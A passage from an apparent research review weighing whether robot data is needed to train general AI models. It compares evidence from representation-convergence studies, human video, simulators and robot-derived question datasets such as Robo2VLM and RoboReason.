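which measures how much more often a occurs near b than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one caption and one picture, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for captions as for pictures, and both models end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues list mass, force and torque among the possible kinds of observation, so under these assumptions a force sensor would teach a model nothing that captions couldn't.

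The two boxes that look alike but differ in mass break the assumption, because the same picture then goes with two different force readings. Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They expect that two models can agree only as far as their data share information, and they don't know whether that matters in practice. They add that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits its data.

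If all data are views of one reality, images should help train a language model, and Huh and colleagues expect some number of pixels to be as useful for this as one word. By the same reasoning, robot data should help too. Their hypothesis therefore supports the claim that a model can do without robot data if it has enough of everything else, but counts against the claim that robot data is useless.

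Critics have mostly attacked the measurement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that a picture's nearest neighbours are often not very near in a set of only 1,024. Two models may both match a car with the same other car only because the set contains no others. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the enlarged collections, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When each neighbour list covered 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew. So vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

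In one example, using a large collection, the vision model matched a car with other cars in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption with captions about the same make of car, whatever the pose. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. A robot needs to know a mug's pose to grasp it by the handle, so text seems to be a poor substitute for pictures here. This doesn't show that robots also need data that pictures can't provide.

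*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found a different flaw. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck. Wider models also score higher on some measures even when the data are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs to estimate the score expected by chance, then corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours survived. Koepke and colleagues reply that this surviving agreement is itself coarse, since it rests on similarly small collections. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis claims one of the strongest forms of agreement but has evidence only for one of the weakest.

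Models may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored only 0.612, which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from their shared design.

The hypothesis still has defenders. Koepke and colleagues had found that newer language models no longer become more similar to vision models as they improve on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to the short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. With careful human-written captions, the models that did better on a test of general knowledge again agreed more with a vision model (correlation 0.66), though scores on school mathematics showed no significant relation. The overlap between vision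 and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

Striking support comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). For each word, they computed the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to output that word. They then used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation that would map these directions from one model to another. With this rotation, they transferred the difference between "elephant" and "dog", words left out of the fitting, from a text-only model to a vision-language model that had been given a photograph of a dog. The vision-language model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. Similar rotations worked both ways between language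 models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

However, those classifiers learned from pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 named categories, so some of the agreement may come from the people who chose the names. Dogs and elephants are also broad categories, where even Koepke and colleagues find agreement. The convergence research makes it plausible that text and images teach much the same thing about what kinds of objects exist. It doesn't cover weight, grip or friction, because none of these studies compared a language model with one trained on force data.

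### A great many weak clues

The argument from scale is that text datasets are far larger than robot datasets. The filtered copy of DROID has 17.8 million time steps with 28 numbers each for the robot's state, or about 500 million numbers. Llama-2, a model from 2023, was trained on two trillion tokens of text, 4,000 times as many. A number from a joint sensor and a word are hardly equivalent, but the ratio shows roughly how weak each clue in the text can be while the clues together still add up to more than the robot's record.

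Suppose a robot can weigh a full kettle to within 10 grams, and a typical written guess is off by 500 grams. The error of an average of n independent guesses shrinks with the square root of n, so

500 ÷ √2,500 = 10 grams

and 2,500 guesses are as good as one weighing. On a web with billions of pages, 2,500 guesses are not many. For everyday objects this is a strong argument.

Averaging written guesses fails in two cases. If most writers forget to count the water and guess a kilogram too low, the average stays too low however many guesses the model trains on. And if hardly anyone writes about a quantity, such as the grip force that crushes a paper cup, the model has little to average.

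Supporters of this view argue that a capable model could work out a physical quantity missing from its data by using other information. It might combine the stiffness of cardboard with the shape of a cup, or a video of a hand closing on the cup with what it knows about skin and muscle. The blogger ameliakmichael goes furthest, suggesting that a sufficiently advanced general model might infer the missing information from existing video, build realistic simulations, or even derive how objects behave from existing knowledge, with little new recording. The blogger concedes in the same post that this may not work. Friction is still hard to simulate, and coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which may be a sign that the field needs more real-world data.

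Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, has moved a little in this direction. In *Language writ large* he still holds that language models completely lack the link between words and things that the senses provide. But he suggests that constraints within human language, which show up only at a very large scale, may explain some of the apparent coherence and depth of the models' writing.

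### What people born blind know about colour

Abdou and colleagues cite two studies, from 2018 and 2020, in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours resemble each other and which objects have which colours. Philosophers had long assumed that such people could have no coherent knowledge of colour. Since the people in the studies had never seen colours, much of what they knew must have come from conversation and reading.

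In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognize by looking the shapes they knew by touch. Huh and colleagues cite a 2011 study of children in this situation, who quickly learned to do so. They read this as a sign that the two senses build similar pictures of the world, which a little experience can connect. Similarly, after seeing a handful of labelled grids, GPT-3 could name directions it had not been shown. If a model that learned from the web is like these children, a small amount of robot data might connect what it knows to the physical world, and a large amount would add little.

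*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness in the comparison with blind people. Blind people have touch, hearing and a sense of their own bodies, and what they learn this way overlaps with what others learn by sight. A text-only model has none of these senses. A model that has text, images and video is in nearly the opposite position to a blind person, because it has sight but lacks touch and movement. The relevant evidence about robot data would come from people who could see and read but had never handled anything, and studies of blindness can't provide it.

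### Where the match with people is weakest

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes settling such arguments by looking for measurable differences between what grounded and ungrounded models know about the same concepts. Where there are none, there is little reason to think grounding matters.

The largest study of this type, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. Raters judged, for example, how pleasant a word is, how easy it is to picture, and how strongly they experience the thing it names through touch, smell or the action of a particular part of the body. According to *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), the four models' ratings were closest to people's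 on features that don't depend on the senses, further away on sensory features and furthest away on motor ones.

The 2023 version of the study gives figures for two of the four models, as correlations with the average human rating.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor features (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
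| How easy the thing is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and OpenAI had published little about the differences. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether the features most closely tied to sight had improved most, as they should have if images were responsible. They found that pattern, with a correlation of 0.77, and it faded or reversed when they used features unrelated to sight as the reference. This is decent evidence that images helped, though a stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without. Ciaccio and Rinaldi report the same advantage on vision-related features for Gemini, the other model trained on images.

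Supporters of robot data can point to this study because the match is weakest for movement, which robot data records, and images didn't close the gap. But for hand and arm actions, which are closest to a robot's work, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with each other. The same was true for touch, though GPT-4 had no touch data. It did worse on movements of the legs, torso and mouth, which a robot arm on a table doesn't make.

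More text might also close some of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later experiment in which further training on part of the human ratings, which are only numbers attached to words, substantially improved models' sensory and motor judgements. But the gap remains in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes two cognitive science experiments, in which participants list the properties of a concept, repeated with 21 recent models. The models differed from people by a large and consistent margin in how they grounded abstract concepts. However, rating and listing tasks measure what a model associates with words, and a model could rate "kick" wrongly and still predict correctly where the ball will go.

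### The BabyLM precedent

Researchers have already asked whether training on images makes a model better at tasks that don't involve images, which is the question this report asks about robot data. The BabyLM challenge is a useful test because teams train language models on only 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track, which is closer to what a child hears than to the whole web. If images help a model learn language, the benefit should be easiest to detect when text is scarce.

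In the first BabyLM Challenge, teams in one track could add data other than language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entries in that track tended to do worse overall than those in the smallest text-only track. The organisers conclude that learning from several kinds of data is difficult in itself and that current designs don't use it efficiently.

The second challenge had a track for models trained on both images and text. The rules in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) allowed 100 million words and any number of images, and the organisers tested the models on language alone as well as on tasks with pictures. No entry beat the organisers' baseline models, which shows how hard it was to use images well. But the baselines were trained on images too, so the contest didn't isolate how images affect language performance.

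Neither challenge was a controlled comparison, since the teams chose their own methods. The result may be different at a much larger scale. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI report in which training a language model jointly with images improved its performance on language tasks. Together, the ratings study and the precedent of images suggest that a new kind of data helps most with features closely related to it, and that any benefit for language in general is small or hard to get. Robot data would be at a disadvantage compared with images, because the collections are much smaller and general models are already trained on images.

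### What a larger model would learn anyway

Text, images and video are enough only if robot data adds nothing that a larger model wouldn't learn without it. Showing that text, images and video teach a lot doesn't establish this. None of the studies above measures it, because none of their models were trained on robot data.

A direct test of whether model size can replace robot data would compare robot data with the same amount of other data at several model sizes. If robot data adds four points to a small model's score, two to that of a model ten times larger and none to that of one a hundred times larger, then size does replace robot data, at least on that test. If robot data adds four points at every size, size doesn't replace it. The test questions also have to be hard enough for the largest model. If it gets 98% right with either kind of data, the gain will shrink because there is little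 room for improvement.

Showing that a gain is close to zero takes more questions than showing that it is large. If both models score around 64% and make their mistakes independently, it takes about 18,000 questions to be fairly sure that a measured gain of zero means a true gain of less than one point either way. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

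Many people who hold this view would accept a weaker version of it. They could grant that robot data raises a model's scores by a point or two and still argue that spending the same money on more photographs, more video or a larger model would raise them more. That is close to the position of Huh and colleagues, who call scale sufficient but not necessarily efficient. The question then is which option improves a model most for the money, and the answer could change if recording people handling objects became cheaper.

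## The case that physical data matters but need not come from robots

Recording people is much faster than recording robots. In one experiment that *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites, people completed 1,400 demonstrations in an hour, while operators steering a robot completed 135. A robot trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of the human recordings scored 128 points, while one trained on three hours of robot data scored 74.

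Results like this support a third view, which holds that a model needs records of physical contact and its effects, and that the web mostly lacks them, but that the contact need not be made by a robot. A person wearing a pressure-sensing glove could push the two look-alike boxes instead, or a simulator could generate the records without real boxes.

### What the substitutes record

The cheapest substitute for robot data is video from a head-mounted camera. Software estimates the camera's motion and the 3D positions of the wearer's hand joints, then converts each hand pose into the closest pose a robot hand can take. The objects are real, so the video shows how they slip, bend and spill. But it doesn't record forces, and the hand positions are only estimates.

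Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, measured how much those estimates reduce the benefit of training on human videos. They trained a robot arm on 150 robot demonstrations per task plus 532 cooking videos (28 hours), which several cameras had filmed at once so that hand positions could be computed accurately. Across six tasks, the arm succeeded about 42% of the time, compared with 12% after training on the robot demonstrations alone. When hand positions were estimated from the head camera alone, it succeeded about 25% of the time, so more than half of the gain disappeared.

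Gloves and wrist trackers measure the hand's pose instead of estimating it. Part of the data in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes from gloves that record the pose of 25 joints. These recordings don't include pressure, so they would show the shape of a hand around a paper cup but not how hard it squeezed.

A hand-held gripper, a copy of a robot's two-fingered hand that a person squeezes, can also record how far it is open. This is hard to measure from video. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, left it out of their human data because they could not reliably judge how far a hand had closed around an object, so their model learned when to grip from robot recordings alone. They still preferred cameras, because people find it difficult to work naturally with a device in their hands.

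A physics simulator calculates what happens when a virtual robot moves. Unlike a recording of a person, it lets a system choose its own actions. It also provides every force, mass and friction value exactly, which is useful even though a real robot can't measure most of them. In a method from a Stanford lecture (2026), a "teacher" controller learns to walk in simulation with full knowledge of the ground and the contacts. A "student" controller then learns to copy it using only the sensors a real robot has.

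The remaining option is to train a model on ordinary video and then on a small amount of robot data, from which it learns how commands to the robot change the image.

### GEN-1, a robot model pretrained on people

Generalist AI, the company behind GEN-0, has taken the third view furthest. Its next model, GEN-1, released in April 2026, was pretrained on more than half a million hours of recordings from low-cost devices that people wore during everyday activities, with no robot recordings. Generalist (2026) reports that about 99% of the model's parameters were trained from scratch, so it inherited almost nothing from a vision-language model. The company calls vision-language training a "helpful crutch" for the period when data on physical interaction is scarce.

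GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. Generalist compared three models on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. On average, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time, GEN-0 64%, and a copy of GEN-0 without pretraining 19%.

The jump from 19% to 64% is the best evidence that the human recordings help, because the two models differ in pretraining. The further rise to 99% came from a combination of more data, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), human guidance and changes to how the model runs. Generalist says GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task. It also mentions shipping "thousands of robot hands" to new places to capture unusual activities, so some of its recordings may resemble robot data more than head-camera video does.

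Generalist did not compare its recordings with an equal number of hours of robot data. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for first-person human video, pretraining the same world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of either human video or robot recordings. They then trained each version on the same 1,500 robot trajectories from 15 tasks and measured the error in its predicted movements on 25 tasks it had not practised.

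The error kept falling as the hours of human video increased, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, but it stalled with robot data. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the human video covers homes, workshops and outdoor scenes, while most robots repeat scripted tasks at a fixed workstation. Their abstract reports a 24% lower error as the advantage of human video, but in the results section 24% is the gap to a model with neither kind of pretraining. The advantage over robot data is therefore smaller, or at least less certain, than the abstract suggests.

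### When human video began to help π0.5

In experiments at Physical Intelligence, Kareer and colleagues found that human video was useless until the model had learned from many kinds of robot data. This finding at first seems to contradict GEN-1.

Researchers picked four chores for the household robot model π0.5 and arranged the data so that one element of each appeared only in human video. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded 14 hours of this video in total. The model then trained on an equal mixture of the video and robot recordings of the most similar chore. The method treated a person as one more type of robot, using the position of the palm and two fingers in place of the gripper's, with no separate step to adapt human hands to robot grippers.

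| Chore | What only the human video showed | Score with robot data alone | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) summarises this as a roughly twofold improvement where robot data is limited. The spice rack and dresser tasks fit that description, but clearing a table gained only ten points. The egg result is the most interesting because the robot data contained no sorting. Without the human video, the robot put eggs into the cartons at random.

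To find out what made this possible, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the variety in their robot data, and with one that also learned from other types of robot. Adding human video gave no benefit at 0 and 25% but clear gains at 75% and above, and the data from other robots increased the gains further. On the egg task, more robot pretraining by itself soon stopped helping, but it kept improving the model's ability to learn from the human video.

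The researchers also tested whether robot recordings of the missing element would have worked better than human video. Data from the target robot was only slightly better for the eggs and the dresser, but much better for clearing a table. Recordings from a different robot arm helped with the table about as much as human video did, which supports the idea of treating a person as another type of robot.

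The likeliest way to reconcile this with GEN-1 is the amount of human data. Fourteen hours may be too little to teach a model how hands and objects behave, so the model needs to know that already. Zheng and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained on 20,854 hours of human video and then tested robots on five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The robots' average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting people's hand movements in new videos followed the formula

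L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. On that reading, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, and the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

Zheng and colleagues still needed robot data, though very little. They added a matched set of about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, in which people and robots did the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of the same cameras. After that, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones were enough for the robot to fold a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrew a bottle cap in 55%. Models trained without the large human dataset, or without the matched set, failed at this.

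Other groups report similar trends. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks rose with each increase in human data, from 0 to 7,831 hours, while the robot data stayed the same. A model called Dyna-2 extended the approach to one million hours, according to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026). However, *HubEgo-100K* cites DexWild, a system that performed worse when human recordings outnumbered robot recordings by too much.

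### Levine's objection to substitutes

Levine, a co-author of the π0.5 experiment, has argued against relying on substitutes for robot data. He thinks they become less useful as models improve, because a more capable model can more easily tell a human hand from a gripper and will learn separate rules for each. If he is right, results from today's small models overstate what human video can do.

The π0.5 results point the other way. In models without robot pretraining, the internal representations of human and robot images formed two separate groups, which merged as the robot data became more varied. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that adding human video brought the representations of the two kinds of image closer together in a vision-language-action model but not in a world-action model. They suggest that a model must encode which kind of hand is in the picture to predict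 future video. A general model that answers questions about images would similarly need to distinguish hands from grippers, though nobody has tested whether doing so limits what it learns from human video.

### Descriptions and movement codes

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from Toyota Research Institute, compares two ways of using the same kind of video. The researchers had 2,271 hours of first-person human video and trained 89 versions of a robot model with different mixtures of data. They tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

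One method was to extract movement codes. A separate network looked at frames spanning one second, compressed the change between them into eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, and learned to reconstruct the later frames from those symbols. The symbols then served as a stand-in for the missing robot commands, and the robot model learned to predict them. For the other method, the researchers gave GPT-5 frames from the video and had it describe in words what both hands were doing with which objects. This produced 9 million samples, which the robot model learned from like any other text about images. (The study also tracked the model's language and vision skills, which suffered after training on robot data alone.)

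The descriptions made the robots better at unfamiliar tasks, at coping with changes in lighting and background, and at following instructions, particularly about objects absent from the robot data. They made no significant difference on familiar tasks. The movement codes also seemed to help with unfamiliar tasks at first, but they added nothing when Lin and colleagues gave both models being compared a phase of training on recordings from many robots. The codes helped only when data from the target robot was scarce, and the benefit shrank as that data grew.

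Li and colleagues saw the same decline with their cooking videos. The gain from human video was about 30 percentage points with 150 robot demonstrations per task and about 12 points with 500.

The success of the descriptions counts somewhat against the third view, because a description is text about a picture. If the most useful thing in human video is which objects people use and what they do with them, ordinary images and captions might supply much of it, as the second view holds. The movement codes, which were closer to a record of physical interaction, did worse. However, they only roughly estimated the movement, and more accurate measurements might do better, as they did for Li and colleagues.

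### Fingers transfer less well than arms

Contact happens at the fingertips, so the third view requires that models can learn about fingers from human recordings. Yuan and colleagues tested this by keeping the robot data fixed and varying the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. With more video, errors in predicting how far a robot's wrist would move fell by 10 to 20%, depending on the model and the robot, but errors for wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently fall.

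The researchers suspect that errors in the estimated hand positions obscure small finger movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. The effect on task success was also small. In a simulated kitchen, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. With 240 attempts per model, chance could produce either difference.

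Zheng and colleagues, unlike Yuan and colleagues, found that finger data helped. When they kept only the wrist information from the human data, their robots gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. They got the best results by converting human hands into the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand. Fingertip positions, the form Yuan and colleagues used, led to unstable grasps. The two groups may have reached different results because they used different formats and because Zheng and colleagues had more than ten times as much data.

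Neither group recorded force. Their models learned about grip from the shape of the hand and from robot practice, so these results give little evidence about whether human recordings can teach a model how hard to squeeze.

### V-JEPA 2 and its 62 hours of robot data

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) has the most lopsided mix of video and robot data. It first learned from more than one million hours of internet video with no action data, using the joint embedding predictive architecture that LeCun advocates. Meta then trained a second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, about a sixth of that dataset and less than 0.01% of the hours of video.

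The model learned from those recordings to predict how a summary of the scene changes after a command. It plans by searching for commands whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed objects in two laboratories without any data from the laboratories' robots and without training for the task.

The test used Franka arms, as DROID does, so the model did not have to adapt to a new body. Picking up and placing objects is also much easier than separating cards or handling a syringe. Still, the experiment shows that a model that has already learned from video how scenes change can learn the effects of commands from few recordings. This agrees with the prediction that a small amount of robot data can connect a web-trained model to the physical world, and that a large amount may add less.

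### Why simulators fail at contact

A simulator is, in the words of jax, in *Fifty Failures a Day*, "infinite, free and safe", but robots trained in one too often fail when they touch real objects. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, expresses the problem as a mismatch between two functions:

next state in simulation = f_sim(x, u, e)

next state in reality = f_real(x, u)

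Here x is the current state, u is the command, and e stands for properties such as mass and friction. Someone has to supply e to the simulator, and the simulator's equations are approximations.

A small error in a simulator's friction value can make a grasp that works in simulation fail in reality. Two fingers that each press on an object with force N can hold it if its weight is less than 2 × μ × N, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how strongly two surfaces grip each other. A half-kilogram mug weighs about 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 6 newtons and the simulator assumes that μ is 0.5, the simulated grip can hold 6 newtons and the mug stays in place. If μ for the real glaze is 0.4, the grip can hold only 4.8 newtons and the mug slides out.

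The usual remedy is to vary friction and mass at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (atomsfrontier, 2026) reports that roboticists have relied on this since 2017, and gives the example of a walking robot with a worn ankle joint that is missing from the simulator. If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.7 in training, the controller learns to press with at least 8.2 newtons, which always holds the mug. But if the object is a full paper cup of the same weight that buckles at 7 newtons, no fixed grip can hold the slipperiest cup without crushing it. The robot then has to detect slipping and respond, and the simulator has to model slipping accurately.

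Small errors in position also cause failures. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports results from a real table that stood 6 millimetres higher than expected. A rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A gripper with some give, running the same trained controller, lifted it in 63.3% and triggered a stop in 16.7%.

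Soft objects and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, but a shirt modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000 for its position alone. How the shirt moves also depends on how its fabric stretches and creases and where its folds rub together. A liquid doesn't even keep the same points next to each other, because it splits into drops and merges again. Simulators can approximate both, but accurate simulations tend to be too slow for millions of practice attempts. Recordings of people handling real objects avoid this problem because they don't require simulation.

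### Building simulations from real scenes

The roboticist Kyle Vedder expects simulation to provide the decisive part of robot training. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he bases this on the history of language models, which first learned to imitate human text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Models that only imitate tend to guess confidently when they don't know the answer, and because they only observe, nothing forces them to learn cause and effect. Vedder argues that practising on problems and being scored on the results removed most of these faults.

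Today's robot models also learn mainly by imitation and are unreliable. People currently address this by correcting the robot's mistakes and adding the corrections to its training data, but Vedder thinks nobody can do this for every new task. He instead has "a high degree of confidence" in copying a real scene into a traditional simulator, letting the robot practise there by trial and error, and transferring what it learns back to the real scene. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the same loop, which turns one physical task into many controllable virtual versions.

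Copying a real kitchen into a simulator closes part of the gap between simulation and reality by providing realistic shapes and clutter. But a scan doesn't reveal the friction of a mug's glaze, so someone still has to measure it or vary it at random. Reinforcement learning is also easier for language models, as Vedder acknowledges. A maths problem is the same in training and in use, whereas a simulated mug only resembles the real one.

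A general model could in principle practise in the same simulated kitchens. Errors in the simulated friction might matter less to it than to a robot, since judging whether a stack of plates will topple takes less precision than carrying the stack. Vedder's argument, however, is about making robots reliable.

### Robot scores and general models

Nearly all of the evidence for substitutes comes from tests of robot performance, so it shows what can replace robot data when the aim is a better robot. The data sources might rank differently for a general model. Human video might be more useful for questions about photographs because it is varied, while robot data might be more useful for predicting what an action will do because it includes exact commands.

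Generalist makes the boldest claim about general intelligence, that a machine can make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia "only through experiencing the physical world." But GEN-1's published results are about chores, and because 99% of the model's parameters were trained from scratch on physical interaction, it is a poor test of what such data would add to a model already trained on Wikipedia.

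V-JEPA 2 comes closer to a test without a robot. On the Something-Something v2 benchmark, it was 77.3% accurate at identifying the action in short videos of people handling objects. It reached this score before the researchers added any robot data, so the result is evidence for the value of video.

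## Whether robot data improves models on tasks without a robot

A few studies trained general models on questions or text made from recordings of physical activity, then tested them on questions, without a robot to control. The models became far better at the kinds of question they had trained on, but improved much less, and sometimes not at all, on ordinary pictures and text. Most of these studies compare the model with itself before the extra training, so few measure whether the recordings help more than the same amount of other data.

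### Questions that a robot's sensors can answer

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robo2VLM*, built a program that turns robot trajectories into multiple-choice questions and takes the answers from the robot's sensor readings. They applied it to 176,139 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a shared pool of recordings from 22 types of robot.

The program first divides each trajectory into phases: the hand approaches an object, steadies itself, holds the object, lets go and resets. It works these out mainly from the gripper. Let s stand for how far the gripper has closed, from 0 (open) to 1 (shut), and Δs for the change since the previous time step. The robot counts as holding something when

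s ≥ τ_c and |Δs| ≤ ε and (force > τ_f or there is no force reading)

where τ_c and τ_f are thresholds and ε is a small tolerance. In other words, the gripper has mostly closed, it has stopped moving, and something is pressing against the hand.

The force condition keeps the program from counting a gripper that has closed on nothing as holding a cup. But of the datasets that Chen and colleagues list, the three with force readings have about 1,000 trajectories in total, while DROID and the recordings behind RT-1, which have no force readings, have about 165,000. So in nearly all the data, a gripper that closes on air and stops would also count as holding something.

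Once the program has the phases, it picks a few representative frames from each trajectory and fills in question templates.

| What the robot recorded | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| How far the gripper is open | Is the robot's gripper open? |
| The hand's position in space | In which direction does the object lie from the hand? |
| Force at the hand | Is the grasp stable? |
| Images from two lenses side by side | Which of the marked points is closest to the camera? |
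| The order of the phases | What will the robot do next? |

Each question has five options. The program makes the wrong ones clearly wrong, for example by drawing arrows at a wide angle to the true direction. It sometimes replaces the right answer with "none of the above" to detect guessing. The program produced more than three million questions, from which Chen and colleagues selected 684,710, covering 463 scenes and 3,396 tasks. The whole process took about 2,900 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips.

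### What LLaVA learned from 50,000 questions

For the training experiment, Chen and colleagues sampled 60,000 questions and set 10,000 aside for testing. They trained LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, on 10,000 to 50,000 of the rest. They changed only the language part of the model and froze the part that processes images, so any improvement had to come from better use of what the model already perceived.

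Training on all 50,000 questions raised LLaVA's accuracy from 29.34% to 80.24% at judging whether the robot can reach an object, and from 47.65% to 68.03% at judging whether the robot has completed its task. Most other categories also improved as the training set grew, though after training on 10,000 questions the model was worse than before at judging spatial relationships and identifying the goal of a task.

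The jump to 80% is less impressive than it looks. Qwen 2.5 VL-32B, another open model, reached 90.5% on the same category without training on these questions when prompted to reason step by step. LLaVA started close to 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options, so it may have struggled with the question format. In training, it may also have learned which answer is most common, since operators mostly record tasks that the arm can do. Training on 50,000 five-option questions about any subject might have produced some of the gain, but Chen and colleagues did not train such a model for comparison.

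Robot data should help most with questions about spatial relationships, because the hand's exact position gives the answer. Human accuracy on these questions was 60%. According to the paper's text, the best model was the trained LLaVA, at 19.42%. But the main results table lists that same score for an untrained LLaVA 1.6 and 22.31% for Qwen 2.5 VL-72B, so one of the entries is probably a mistake. Either way, no model did noticeably better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single image lacks the depth information needed. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous, since human accuracy was only 60%.

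Other details don't match either. The untrained LLaVA 1.6 models score about 30% on task completion in the main table, not 47.65%, and an appendix names Llama 3.2 as the trained model. There is little doubt that the model improved, but the size of the improvements is uncertain.

All these test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. The results on the *Robo2VLM* project page and in Chen and colleagues' NeurIPS slides also cover only that dataset's questions. The evidence therefore supports only near transfer.

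### An outside test for DROID images

Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026) did include an outside test in *RoboReason*. They used images from DROID to make three kinds of sorting puzzle, in which a model puts shuffled frames of a task in the order they happened, sorts objects by their distance from the camera, or sorts them from left to right. They trained six versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, each on about 8,900 puzzles of one kind. For each kind, one version learned from the correct answers and the other through reinforcement learning.

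Models did best on the puzzles they had practised. Before training, Qwen put three frames in the right order 18.0% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. After training on correct answers, it did so 50.7% of the time. The same kind of training raised sorting by distance from 22.3% to 31.7% and sorting from left to right from 53.7% to 61.3%. But the skills hardly transferred from one kind of puzzle to another. The version trained to order frames gained less than four points on sorting by distance and less than two on sorting from left to right.

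The outside test, SAT, consists of questions about space and movement that don't involve robot arms. The untrained model scored 70.67%. Two of the six trained versions got the same score, and the other four scored between 68.67% and 69.33%. These percentages are consistent with a 150-question test, so the largest drop would be three questions, which could easily be chance. The abstract nevertheless says that the training improves visual reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions about why a robot had failed, only one of the six versions improved, from 62.6% to 63.1%.

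This is weaker evidence against robot data than it seems, because the puzzles used very little of what robots record. Distances came from a model that estimates depth from a single image, and GPT-5 named the objects. A person checked the test set and found that 27% of the distance puzzles had at least one object in the wrong place. The training didn't use joint angles, gripper readings or force. The experiment tested whether pictures taken by robots help a general model, and on this test they didn't.

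### Models that learned from a mixture

Larger projects have reported gains on many outside tests. They trained on robot recordings mixed with other data, which makes the gains larger but also makes it harder to tell how much the robot recordings contributed.

In *Vlaser*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the open VLM InternVL3 on about six million questions and answers. The mixture included Robo2VLM's questions, other robot questions, scans of rooms, first-person video, planning exercises and two million examples from robot simulators. Across 12 tests of embodied reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter version's average score rose from 22.3 to 51.3.

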